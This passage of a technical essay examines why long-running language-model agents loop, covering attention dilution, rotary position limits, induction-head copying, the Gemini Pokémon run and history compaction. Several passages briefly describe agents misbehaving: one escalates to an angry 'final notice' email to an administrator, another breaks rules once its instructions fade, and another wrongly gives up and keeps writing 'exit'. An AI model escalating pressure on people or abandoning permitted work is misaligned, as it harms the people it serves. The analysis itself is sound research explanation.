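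To find the cause, the researchers examined layer 19 of the model's 28, where it settles on the first digit of its answer. They split the layer's attention output into the part from the gold document and the part from everything else. The gold part made up 0.91 of the output's size with 500 documents, 0.19 with 2,500 and 0.01 with 10,000. The total output shrank by only about a third, so the layer was still passing on plenty of information, but from the wrong documents. Some heads still found the gold document. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in the layer ranked it first for 33% of the questions, though the model answered only 18.8% correctly.

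Simple dilution explains less of the gold document's loss of attention than the paper's main text suggests. In the six heads that do the retrieving, the document's share of the attention weight fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, which is a fall in odds by a factor of about 2,500. Making the collection 20 times as large accounts for a factor of 20, which alone would have left the document with a share of about 19%. The remaining factor of about 125 arose because its score fell relative to other documents' scores. A document's keys hardly depend on the collection, so the change must come mainly from the query, which the model builds in earlier layers while attending to the whole input. Dilution in those layers may have degraded the query, but the study doesn't test this.

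The two modified versions are stronger evidence that spreading attention does harm, because they change the attention but not the task. In one, Gollapudi and colleagues trained BlockSearch with log-*n* scaling. The other uses document-level sparse attention, a form of top-*k* in which the model ranks the documents by its own attention scores at layer 16 and passes only the top 256 to the later layers. On MS MARCO, each version closed most of the gap to the dense retriever at 10,000 documents, and together they reached about 20%. On HotpotQA, log-*n* scaling reached 56.8% and sparse attention reached 78.5%.

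Accuracy also seems to follow the gold document's share of attention. In the unmodified model, that share was 0.018 with 5,000 documents, and the model got 18.8% right. With log-*n* scaling, the share was 0.019 with 10,000 documents, and the model got 16.5% right. Accuracy was therefore similar when the share was about the same, even with twice as many documents. These results also show that a model can make some use of a document that gets only about 2% of the attention.

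The study offers weaker support for dilution in large commercial models. Google's Gemini-3-flash fell from 95% to 16.2% on the MS MARCO test, which Gollapudi and colleagues present as the same collapse. But Gemini stayed within about four points of the dense retriever at every size, so its fall is about what the harder task alone would produce. Nobody outside Google can inspect its attention weights to check whether dilution also played a part.

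### From weak attention to a repeated action

Attention dilution is one way an agent could lose track of an old search and run it again. By step 60, the record of a search from step 5 may receive so little attention that the model chooses its next action almost as if the search had never happened. Researchers can test the extreme case, in which the record is missing altogether, by deleting it.

The theorem covers the shrinking weight, and the retrieval study measured the harm this did in one small model. It is a conjecture that the same thing happens to the record of an agent's past action, and a further conjecture that the agent then repeats the action rather than doing something else. With 10,000 documents, BlockSearch still gave 78 different codes for 100 questions, so it didn't fall back on a single answer when it failed. However, its layer-19 output became less specific to each question.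 The average similarity between outputs for different questions rose from 0.47 to 0.90, where 1 means they point in the same direction. An agent whose internal state depended so little on its latest result might well choose the same action twice. But BlockSearch answers each question from scratch, so the study can't show what happens over successive steps.

Dilution also doesn't easily explain breakdowns late in a run. In the 84-step run described earlier, the context grows from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. A token with a lead of 8 would start with 60% of the attention weight, have 8.5% by step 20, and end with 2.3%. Most of the loss comes in the first quarter of the run. If agents usually break down late, dilution could explain this only if there were some threshold below which a small further loss suddenly matters.

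Dilution hides a loop less as the loop goes on, because each repeated search adds another record of the same search, and the records' attention weights add up. If 60 records each contain one token with a lead of 8, these tokens together hold 64% of the weight in a context of 100,000 tokens, where a single one would hold 3%. By step 100, the repeated search may receive more attention than anything else in the context. A model that took this as a sign of failure would stop, so if it continues, the reason is more likely to be how it responds to repetition than how little of its history it can attend to.

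A related result might explain why a model doesn't notice how often it has tried something. An attention head gets the same output from averaging 40 identical values as from averaging 41, so the average alone doesn't show how many there were. Vasylenko and colleagues restate a 2024 theorem by Barbero and colleagues about softmax transformers. If two inputs differ by one extra token, the model's final internal states for their last tokens become almost identical as the inputs grow. When Vasylenko and colleagues tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the difference between these states shrank quickly towards zero under softmax, while α-entmax preserved it.

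Real tool calls occur at different positions and often return different outputs, so 40 searches in an agent's log are less alike than 40 copies of one value. To stop searching, an agent also only has to register that it has searched before, which doesn't require an exact count. The theorem makes miscounting plausible in long repetitive histories, but it doesn't explain how the repetition starts.

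### Attention entropy as a warning sign

If dilution does cause breakdowns, attention entropy should rise before they happen. In *Limited Reasoning Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve hard mathematics problems in many written steps. They report that entropy, averaged over all heads and layers, rises sharply two to four tokens before the reasoning collapses. Their system, Halo, adds up a risk score based on entropy. When the score reaches a limit, Halo has the model summarise its verified progress, deletes the rest and continues from the summary.

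To calibrate the score, they marked by hand the first step at which the solution went wrong in each of 100 problems. They labelled every earlier step stable and every later one unstable, then fitted a statistical model that predicts the label from entropy. The boundary between the two labels was 2.94, which is the entropy of attention spread evenly over about 19 tokens.

Unstable steps come later than stable ones by construction, and softmax entropy tends to rise as text accumulates. Almost any quantity that grows during a solution, such as the number of tokens written so far, would separate the two groups to some extent. The calibration does not include token count as a baseline. A fair test would compare solutions that had gone wrong with solutions of equal length that had not.

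Li and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between the running risk score and the model's drift away from correct reasoning. Both can build up over a solution, so length may again explain much of the correlation. A more basic problem is that they describe drift as the distance between the internal state of Llama 3 70B, an open model, and that of GPT-4o, whose internal states OpenAI doesn't publish. Even if it did, a distance between the states of two different models would have no clear meaning.

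Other figures in the paper conflict. The ordinary accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the Omni-MATH problems is 12.5% in one table and 76.8% in another. The tables name slightly different versions of Llama, but that can hardly explain a gap of 64 points. In the paper's illustration, entropy is normally 0.8 and jumps to 3.2 at step 15, where the risk score reaches 5.2. Under the published formula, an entropy of 0.8 lowers the score at each step, so the score couldn't have reached 5.2. These problems make it hard to rely on the reported warning of two to four tokens.

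Even a sound version of this result would be more about mistakes than loops. The paper defines "collapse" as the first step that departs from a correct solution, though in one example a model solves a counting problem twice, then expresses doubt about its answer and starts to loop. Averaging over all attention heads may also hide the signal. In layer 19 of BlockSearch, six of the sixteen heads gave the gold document a negligible share of attention at every collection size, and Gollapudi and colleagues excluded them because they would have hidden most of the fall in that share. A monitor for agents would probably have to track the few heads that look up past actions, and someone would first have to identify them.

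### Why dilution doesn't predict escalation

Dilution makes information in the context harder to use, but it doesn't determine what the agent does without that information. It should also make escalation less likely. In the earlier example, an agent waiting for access to a server has already sent the administrator two reminders. If those messages had faded from its attention, it should send another polite first reminder. To write an angrier "final notice" instead, it has to use the fact that it has written before and received no answer, so the earlier messages must still be influencing it.

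Dilution might play a smaller part by weakening the effect of an instruction at the start of the context, such as a rule to stay courteous or to wait a day between messages. That could remove a restraint, but it wouldn't explain the growing urgency, which most likely comes from the agent's own earlier emails.

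## Running past the lengths a model was trained on

Dilution depends on how many tokens compete for attention, but long inputs can also cause problems because of the distances between tokens. A model learns to handle distances from its training texts, and an input longer than those texts contains distances that never occurred in them. Researchers call the ability to handle such inputs length generalization.

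### How a model knows word order

An attention head's score for two tokens is the dot product of a query and a key, which by itself doesn't depend on the tokens' positions. Most open models add position information with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

The method splits a query of, say, 128 numbers into 64 pairs and treats each pair as a clock hand. At position *m*, hand *j* turns by the angle *m*θⱼ, where

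θⱼ = *b*^(−2*j*/*d*).

Here *d* is the length of the query (128), *j* runs from 0 to 63, and *b* is a constant called the base, which was 10,000 in Meta's first LLaMA models. The key's hands turn in the same way. When the head multiplies query and key, only the difference between their turns matters, so the score depends on the distance *s* between the tokens:

score(*s*) = Σⱼ [*A*ⱼ cos(*s*θⱼ) + *B*ⱼ sin(*s*θⱼ)].

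The numbers *A*ⱼ and *B*ⱼ come from the content of the two tokens.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key vectors, with each pair turning at a different speed. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that in Llama 3, which has a RoPE base of 500,000, the fastest pair makes 5,215 turns over 32,768 tokens and the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn. Fast rotations help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart, while slow ones let it compare content over long distances.

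Rotary position embeddings encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers at different speeds, and the slow pairs cause trouble on long inputs. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) point out in *YaRN* that some pairs never complete a turn in training. By their formula, this is true of 23 of the 64 pairs in the first LLaMA, which had a window of 2,048 tokens. Over that distance the fast pairs pass through every angle many times, but the slowest turns only 14 degrees. At 4,096 tokens it reaches 27 degrees, an angle the model never had to interpret in training.

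An angle the model did not see in training can produce an extreme attention score. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) explain that a sum of so many waves can follow almost any curve, so scores that stay moderate within the trained range may take almost any value outside it. When they fitted such a sum to random points, its value stayed roughly between −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048, but exceeded 8,000 at longer distances. Softmax would give a token with that score practically all the weight, the opposite of dilution.

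These curves didn't come from a real model, though, and Chen and colleagues note that penalising large coefficients when fitting the curves avoids the explosion. *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension* (2024) tests the cause more directly. A Llama model's attention pattern changed abruptly past its trained length of 4,000 tokens, and the change disappeared when the researchers removed the rotation.

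### What happens past the limit

Perplexity is the usual measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Chen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.2 for LLaMA 7B on books at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096, a level they compare to that of an untrained model.

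A model running past its trained length can fail to use nearby text as well as distant text. Chen and colleagues report that it can't answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900, only 100 tokens away. Training covered that distance, but the model also has to compute attention scores for tokens nearly 3,000 positions back, which training did not cover, and those scores probably disrupt its attention to nearer tokens.

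Newer models fail less abruptly. In *Jet-Long*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran RULER on several open models at and beyond their native windows, the lengths their developers trained them to handle. The table gives average scores for the models without any adaptation to the longer input.

| Model | Native window (tokens) | Score at native window | At twice the length | At four times the length |
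|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8,192 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32,768 | 63.9 | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32,768 | 77.6 | 61.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 262,144 | 74.7 | 67.2 | 26.8 |

The added difficulty of longer versions of the tasks can't account for drops this large. Qwen3-8B lost only 7 points between 4,096 and 32,768 tokens, but 75 between 32,768 and 131,072.

Perplexity can miss the early part of the decline. The base version of Qwen3-8B had a perplexity of 9.3 at 32,768 tokens, 9.2 at 65,536 and 79 at 131,072. The chat version in the table had already lost 16 RULER points at 65,536 tokens. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) describes models with a badly chosen RoPE base that keep a low perplexity but cannot retrieve information from far back in the context. An agent in this state might write fluently while failing to retrieve much of its own history.

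Perplexity tests score existing text, and RULER scores don't distinguish a wrong answer from a loop, so neither shows what a model writes when it fails. Text generated at a perplexity above 1,000 would presumably be meaningless, but this is an inference from the error rate. The clearest loops so far occurred well within the lengths a model was trained on. After a prompt of 5,000 words, far short of its trained length of 32,768 tokens, Qwen3-8B began repeating that it might go to the beach.

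*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) offers one explanation for why copying can fail both within and beyond the trained length. Models with rotary encoding copy partly by tracking positions, which breaks down past the trained length. They also copy by matching the surrounding text, which becomes ambiguous when similar passages recur. An agent's log full of near-identical commands could cause this ambiguity at any length.

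### Early ways to stretch the window

In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed position interpolation, which lets existing models run on longer texts by shrinking the position numbers to fit the trained range. To stretch a window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, it divides every position by four, so the model treats token 8,000 as if it were at position 2,000. This alone lowered LLaMA 7B's perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 1,000 to below 20, and 1,000 steps of further training lowered it to 6.95. Training on longer texts without shrinking the positions extended the effective window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens, even after more than 10,000 steps.

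Interpolation slows all the rotations that encode position equally, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN, the method of Peng and colleagues, leaves the fast rotations unchanged. For Llama models, it fully slows rotations that make less than one turn within the trained length, partly slows those that make between one and 32 turns, and doesn't slow the rest. It also multiplies all attention scores by a factor that grows as the context is extended further, which sharpens the attention weights and helps counter dilution.

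Extending a model's context window raises the length it can handle but doesn't remove the limit. Peng and colleagues extended the window of Llama 2 7B to 16 times its original length. On mathematical texts, the model's perplexity was 2.42 at the new limit of 65,536 tokens and above 10 at 131,072 tokens. A version extended to 32 times the original length had a perplexity of 2.37 at 131,072 tokens.

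Another approach was to keep only recent tokens' keys and values, which a model stores so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Llama 2 13B. Keeping them for only the latest 1,024 tokens raised the model's perplexity on a book to 5,158. Keeping them for the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 gave a perplexity of 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

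Xiao and colleagues explain this by the rule that attention weights add up to one. When no token is relevant to a head, the weight still has to go somewhere, and models learn to put it on the first tokens, which they call attention sinks. Deleting the sinks pushes that weight onto other tokens. Their system, StreamingLLM, keeps the sinks and renumbers the remaining tokens so that no distance exceeds the trained range. It stayed stable over 4 million tokens, but the model still can't use anything that has left its memory, so an agent run this way could keep writing good sentences after its task description is gone.

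A harness that deletes old steps from the context doesn't normally trigger the sink failure. If the model reprocesses the shortened text from scratch, the new first tokens can serve as sinks. Xiao and colleagues found that recomputing the recent text this way works well but is much slower.

### What long-context models do now

Developers now usually train models for long windows by raising the base of the rotary position encoding and continuing training on longer texts. Raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 lengthens the slowest rotation's full turn from about 54,000 tokens to about 2.6 million, so the same distance between tokens produces a much smaller angle. Some newer designs leave position encoding out of certain layers. Vasylenko and colleagues found that all the attention methods they compared did better on long inputs with a mix of heads that have no position encoding and heads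 that penalise distance.

Stretching is still common in open models. *LeRoPE* (2026) calls it the standard remedy for inputs beyond the trained length, and Tang and colleagues describe it as the dominant way to deploy open models on long inputs. Their own method leaves the positions of the latest 2,048 tokens unchanged and gives each group of more distant tokens a shared position number. The groups get larger only as the input gets longer. At four times its native window, Qwen3-8B scored 68.9 on RULER with this method, compared with 3.0 without it.

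Stretching a model's context window by a fixed factor can hurt its performance even on inputs that would have fitted the original window. With YaRN switched on, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 70.3 to 17.2 at 16,384 tokens, half its native window, and at least a tenth of its replies were empty in one or more test sets. Qwen3-8B lost only 7 points at the same length. Tang and colleagues chose the YaRN settings and were promoting a rival method, so better settings might do less harm. Still, an agent running on a small stretched model could start to return empty replies at lengths within the model's original window.

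### Long distances are rare in training

Even within the trained range, long distances between tokens are much rarer in the training data than short ones. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that in a text of *L* tokens, a distance of *i* occurs *L* − *i* times. A text of 2,048 tokens therefore contains 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at a distance of 2,047.

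If every training text filled the window, distances between tokens longer than half the window would make up 25% of the total, and those longer than three quarters of it about 6%. Real training sets also contain many short documents, which make long distances rarer. An and colleagues report shares below 20% and 5% in SlimPajama, a public training set.

To see whether this matters, they trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one with a 2,048-token window and one with a 4,096-token window. After every 10 billion tokens of training, they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and asked the model to find them. They ran 500 tests at each length, and lengthened the text by 128 tokens at a time until the model could no longer find at least two of them.

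The model with the longer window reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion to reach the same length. But both reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens when that distance between tokens had appeared about 100 billion times in their training. The number of times a distance appeared in training therefore predicted effective length better than window size or total training did, though two small models are weak evidence for a general rule.

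An and colleagues then tested the idea on existing models without retraining them. Their method, STRING, replaces the distances that were rarest in training with more common ones. In a window of about 131,000 tokens, it treats a token 120,000 positions back as if it were about 76,000 back. At about 128,000 tokens, STRING raised Llama 3.1 8B's RULER score by only 3 points, but it raised Llama 3.1 70B's from 66.6 to 81.7 and Qwen2 72B's from 53.7 to 84.6.

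This is better evidence than the training experiment because the model, the text and the number of tokens competing for attention all stay the same. Dilution from the number of tokens alone can't explain the gain. Undertrained distances are probably a large part of why these models couldn't use their full windows in 2024. But the benefit was smaller on work closer to an agent's, with both Llama models improving by only about 4 points on a code-debugging test.

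More training might not remove the problem entirely. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off built into rotary encoding. Components that rotate quickly with position can make the attention score fluctuate so much with distance that the wrong token scores higher. In their illustration, a query for "country" scores "France" above "chair" at one distance and below it at another. Components that rotate slowly avoid these reversals but barely distinguish neighbouring positions. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison must have one problem or the other beyond some length. The proof concerns a single attention head, and a model has many heads that could divide the work.

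### How often agents reach the limit

An agent on a commercial service should rarely run past the trained length unnoticed. Services normally reject a request that exceeds the window or cut it to fit, so the agent gets an error or loses some history. The earlier example agent can fit 132 steps in a 200,000-token window, and many harnesses shorten the history before then. Developers seldom publish how much of a closed model's window they covered in training, so outsiders usually can't be certain that the whole window falls within the trained length.

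The risk is greater when someone runs an open model on their own machines, because they can set the context limit above the native window. To motivate their work, Tang and colleagues write that agents' reasoning and tool records routinely exceed the pretraining window tenfold, but they don't count how often this happens.

Suppose the example agent runs on Qwen3-8B with no stretching and a limit of 128,000 tokens. It passes the native window at step 21. The model's RULER scores are roughly 61, 20 and 3 at the context lengths the agent reaches around steps 42, 64 and 84. This mechanism would produce a steep, late collapse, which dilution doesn't easily explain. In a log, the collapse could look like accumulated failures, but it depends on context length. If each step added 500 tokens instead of 1,500, the fall from 61 to 20 would come between steps 127 and 193. Cutting the context back below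 32,768 tokens should also restore the model's performance.

Past the hard limit, an agent might produce meaningless text, malformed tool calls or empty replies. It might also repeat a search because it can't use the result it has just received. Ordinary trouble with old information doesn't explain that failure, because the result is new. Exceeding the limit is a poor explanation for escalation, since a model with badly disrupted attention is unlikely to write a well-formed email that refers correctly to two earlier ones.

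Undertrained distances would do more selective damage. An agent near the end of its window could lose its original instructions or an early search but still handle recent results normally. It might then break a rule or repeat work it had already done. This can't happen early in a run, because a context of 40,000 tokens contains no distance longer than 40,000, however large the window is. Neither problem can explain breakdowns under a 30,000-token cap in models trained on much longer texts.

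## Copying from a growing history

Besides paying too little attention to old steps, a model can follow its history too closely. Language models readily continue patterns. If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually reply with a French word. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and people use it to teach a model a task by example. An agent's context is also full of examples, but these are the agent's own actions, and many of them may have failed. If the last ten entries in a log are the same search, the model may well continue the pattern with an eleventh.

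### How a model copies a tool call

Much of this copying comes from induction heads, a kind of attention head that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines by its behaviour. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely to come next.

Suppose an agent's log contains the call "search auth bug" and the reply "no results", and the model has just written "search" at the start of its next call. If each word is one token, the copying goes like this:

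1. The head matches the current token, "search", with its earlier occurrence and attends to the token that came right after it, "auth". It can do this because an earlier layer has already added information to each token about the token before it.
2. The head's output raises the probability of "auth", and the model writes it.
3. "Auth" is now the current token, and the same process leads to "bug".
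4. In the log, the call ended after "bug", so the model ends its call there too. The harness runs the same search again.

Nothing in these steps depends on whether the search worked.

The match doesn't have to be exact. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) removed the 1% and 3% of heads that did the most matching, and concluded that few-shot learning depends on them and on a "fuzzy" form of the same process. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. An agent that writes "search authentication error" could therefore be copying an earlier search that was worded differently, and a check for identical calls would miss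 it.

Text that repeats often also keeps its total share of attention as the context grows, because the copies' attention weights add up. If every 1,500-token step of the example agent's run contains the same call, and one token in each copy scores 8 more than the surrounding text, each copy's share of the weight falls from about 5% at step 12 to 0.8% at step 84. Their combined share, however, stays at about two thirds. The combined share falls as the amount of other text between copies grows. At step 84, it would be about 85% with 500 tokens per step and about half with 3,000.

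### Repetition makes more repetition likely

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how a sentence's probability changes each time it recurs. The researchers trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, gave it texts that repeated one sentence 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

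By the second copy, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first, even when the sentence was made of random words. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. For sentences that were more probable to begin with, it rose faster and levelled off at a higher value. An agent's own actions are probable text for the model that generated them, so repetition should reinforce them especially easily.

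How long a loop lasts depends on how high that ceiling is. If an agent repeats its last call with probability *p* at every step, it makes on average *p* / (1 − *p*) more copies before it does something else. The average is one copy when *p* is 0.5, nine at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. An average of sixty identical searches would require a probability of about 0.98, and if the call is ten tokens long, each token would need a probability of about 0.998. These figures assume that the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. The loops that Xu and colleagues set out to explain occur when a model always picks the most likely token. Such a loop continues for as long as the repeated text stays even slightly more likely than the alternatives.

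They also trained the model to lower a sentence's probability each time it recurs. This reduced repetition without making the model's predictions worse. But when the repetitive training texts were only 150 tokens long, the tendency to repeat gradually returned in longer texts. Training a model not to repeat itself in short replies might similarly fail to protect an agent with a long history.

Researchers disagree about where the tendency comes from. Only 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia data repeat the sentence before them, so models are unlikely to have learned whole-sentence loops by imitating human writers. Yet *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and treats it as unsettled whether training data or copying circuits cause the repetition.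 Induction heads may also be only part of the mechanism. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work from 2025 that found two separate mechanisms of repetition, only one of which depends on learning from examples in the context.

### Newer and larger models

A small model from 2022 is weak evidence about how current agents behave. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested whether three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 copy earlier actions. The model had to choose among ten buttons with different average rewards, and its prompt listed earlier choices and their rewards. The researchers filled this history with random choices and then repeated the last one up to 100 times.

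The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when that button gave poor rewards. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14% of the time, and it became less certain of its choice as the repetitions increased, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found. However, it settled early on the best button it had tried. With ten buttons and 50 turns, it left about a third of them untried.

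In *Circular Reasoning*, however, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found no clear relation between a model's size and how often it looped. They wrote 700 problems meant to provoke loops, including long divisions and logic puzzles. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of problems on which each got stuck repeating digits or statements.

| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated statements |
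|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, before reasoning training | 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4 | 0.3 |

These rates are far above normal because the problems were chosen to cause loops. On a set of competition mathematics problems, neither Gemini nor Claude looped. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

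Duan and colleagues also traced how the loops of statements begin. The model reaches an impasse and starts many sentences with "But" or "Wait". It goes over the same ideas in new words before it starts repeating itself exactly, and its next tokens then become almost certain. Copying may therefore sustain a loop that it didn't start. In an agent, the impasse could be a bug it can't find, and its first few repeated searches might be reasonable attempts to make progress.

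### The agent's own replies as examples

An agent's loop can stretch over many steps, unlike a reasoning loop, which happens within one reply. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for copying between steps in eight text-based tasks, including mazes, online shopping and a crafting game. They found that when a model writes a token, it pays extra attention to tokens near the same position in its earlier replies, as if it were filling in a template.

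As the history grew, the model's attention to its own replies increased while its attention to the results of its actions stayed about the same. Each step adds both a reply and a result, so the amount of text alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the template-like attention made up only about 2% of the final layer's total in Qwen3-8B. That figure is an average over all heads, so a few heads could still copy strongly.

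Qwen3-8B repeated its previous action on 22% of steps in the maze and 28% in the crafting game. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 17% and 6% of steps, respectively. Moving in the same direction twice in a row is often correct in a maze, so the crafting game is probably the better measure of bad repetition.

A separate maze experiment gives more direct evidence of copying. Wan and colleagues started an agent from the same position with one of two four-step histories, in which it had either moved directly there (left, left, up, up) or gone back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agent did much worse after the looping history, although the two were equally long. An agent that has gone back and forth has also learned less about the maze, so copying doesn't explain the whole difference.

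The bad opening continued to hurt the agent's performance after it had left the context. One harness kept only the six most recent steps, so the four-step opening soon dropped out, but the agent still scored only 3.1% over 64 attempts. The agent may have copied the pattern into its own moves, which would have put new copies in the window as the old ones left. With another harness, which periodically cut the history back to a single step, the agent scored 32.8% from the same opening, even though both harnesses kept about six steps on average.

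In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to prefer actions it had chosen with a short history over those it had chosen with a long one. Its average score with a full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0. The harness still kept the full history, which suggests that some of the harm came from how the model responded to it. But the training used the same eight tasks as the test, so familiarity may account for part of the gain. Llama 3.1 8B also didn't improve. Wan and colleagues say they haven't proved that the attention pattern causes the poor performance.

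Copying can also make an agent keep giving up. In one household task, an agent got an unexpected result, concluded that the task was impossible and wrote "exit". It kept writing "exit" until the harness cut its history. The first "exit" came from a mistaken judgement, but copying plausibly explains the later ones.

### Gemini Plays Pokémon

The best-known report of copying in a commercial agent concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*. Joel Zhang, a developer unconnected with Google, began live-streaming the game in March 2025, and Google describes the project in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the model. The harness gave Gemini a screenshot and a text description drawn from the game's memory, and turned its replies into button presses. It stored the actions in the context and replaced them with a summary every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the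 same context and criticised the play.

The agent finished the game after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run with a fixed harness took 406.5 hours. But when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended towards "repeating actions from its vast history rather than synthesizing novel plans". Gemini 2.5 Pro has a window of more than a million tokens, so the repetition appeared when the window was roughly a tenth full.

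Google calls the observation anecdotal. It concerns one agent, with no count of the repeated actions and no comparison with a shorter or more varied history. The repetition in the context may also have been a result of getting stuck rather than the cause, since a player stuck in a cave produces a long record of similar moves.

*Gemini 2.5* also reports that the harness could hand a route-finding problem to a separate copy of the model, which often worked with more than 100,000 tokens and planned paths of up to 50 moves. A long input didn't stop the model from making new plans when the input contained a map and a puzzle rather than a record of past play. But the model's score on an eight-needle retrieval test fell from 58% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens to 16.4% at a million. Gemini retrieved information less reliably from very long inputs, which may have contributed to the repetition.

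Some of the agent's worst fixations depended on what was in its context. It spent many hours looking for tea to give to a guard, though the tea exists only in a later remake of the game. False beliefs like this could get into its goals and summaries and take a long time to remove. *Gemini 2.5* links this "context poisoning" to the loops. In other episodes, low health in the agent's team led the model to write repeatedly that it had to heal or escape, and it sometimes stopped using the route-finding tool. The report calls these episodes "panic". They were set off by events in the game, so they could presumably happen at any context length.

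### Where dilution and copying disagree

Any added text should make loops more likely if dilution causes them. If copying is the cause, uniform and repetitive text should do the most harm, and unrelated text might help by separating the repeated actions.

| Change to an agent's history | If dilution causes loops | If copying causes loops |
|---|---|---|
| Add unrelated text between identical calls | More loops | Fewer loops |
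| Repeat one call many times in a short context | Few loops | Many loops |
| Replace identical calls with varied ones of the same length | Little change | Fewer loops |

The button experiment tests the second row. Each history entry was one short line, so 100 repetitions probably came to less than 2,000 tokens. Dilution is mild at that length, yet the smallest Gemma model copied almost every time. The largest model rarely copied, so the result supports the copying explanation mainly for small models. The maze openings test the third row and also support copying, though less firmly because the better opening held more information.

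Copying alone doesn't explain everything, because it can get worse as the input grows. In tests by Hsieh and colleagues, Yi-34B copied a worked example from its prompt at 128,000 tokens but not on short inputs. Dilution may have weakened the instructions while leaving the example easy to continue. Something similar could happen in agents, since Wan and colleagues report that attention to the system prompt falls as the history grows. Dilution and copying could then cause a loop together, as the agent attends less to its task while its repeated actions stay prominent.

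Escalation is more consistent with copying than with dilution. If the history contains a polite reminder followed by an urgent one, a model that continues the pattern would write something angrier. But that requires extending a trend, which goes well beyond the literal copying that researchers have traced to induction heads, and none of these experiments tests whether models do this.

The first row of the table also remains untested. An experiment could give an agent a history of 10,000 or 100,000 tokens containing either one failed search or twenty identical ones, with unrelated text filling the rest. It would then count how often the agent's next call repeats that search. If copying is the main cause, the short history with twenty searches should produce the most repeats. If dilution is the main cause, both long histories should produce more repeats than both short ones. The Pokémon run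 can't separate the two causes because its context grew longer and more repetitive at the same time.

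## What happens when the history is summarised or cut

If long contexts cause loops, agents with shorter contexts should loop less. Harnesses already shorten contexts to keep runs going, so researchers can check this directly. But shortening the history also deletes information about what the agent has done, and the agent may reasonably repeat a search it has no record of running.

### Compaction as an algorithm

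Compaction repeats four operations:

1. The harness checks whether a trigger condition holds, such as a context of more than 38,400 tokens.
2. If it does, the harness adds an instruction to summarise the work so far, and the model writes the summary.
3. The harness builds a new context from the original task and the summary. Some harnesses also keep the last few messages word for word.
4. The agent continues from the new context until the trigger condition holds again.

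If the harness in the earlier 84-step run compacts the history at 38,400 tokens (30% of the window) and writes 1,000-token summaries, it does so after steps 25, 49 and 73. At step 84 the context then holds 19,500 tokens instead of 128,000, about what it held at step 12 in the original run. The model reads roughly 1.7 million tokens in total, including the calls that write the summaries, compared with 5.4 million before. If context length causes the breakdowns, step 84 should now be about as safe as step 12 was, even though the agent has taken as many steps and met as many failures as it had by step 84 of the original run.

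Harnesses differ in when they compact. Li and colleagues describe two common policies in their work on self-compacting agents. Reactive compaction waits until the context window is nearly full, so old mistakes can stay in it for a long time. Periodic compaction happens after a fixed number of steps or tokens, even if the agent is halfway through a line of reasoning.

Their own method, SelfCompact, asks the model at regular intervals whether to compact its history. Under a short list of conditions, the model should compact once it has settled a sub-question or is close to an answer, and wait if it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. If the model decides to wait, the harness deletes the question and the run continues unchanged. An agent that recognised it was stuck in a loop would therefore keep its repetitive history.

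Some harnesses delete history without summarising it. Keep-last-N retains only the most recent *N* steps. Discard-all removes the whole history and restarts the agent from the original task, though any files it has changed stay changed.

### Shorter contexts, more loops

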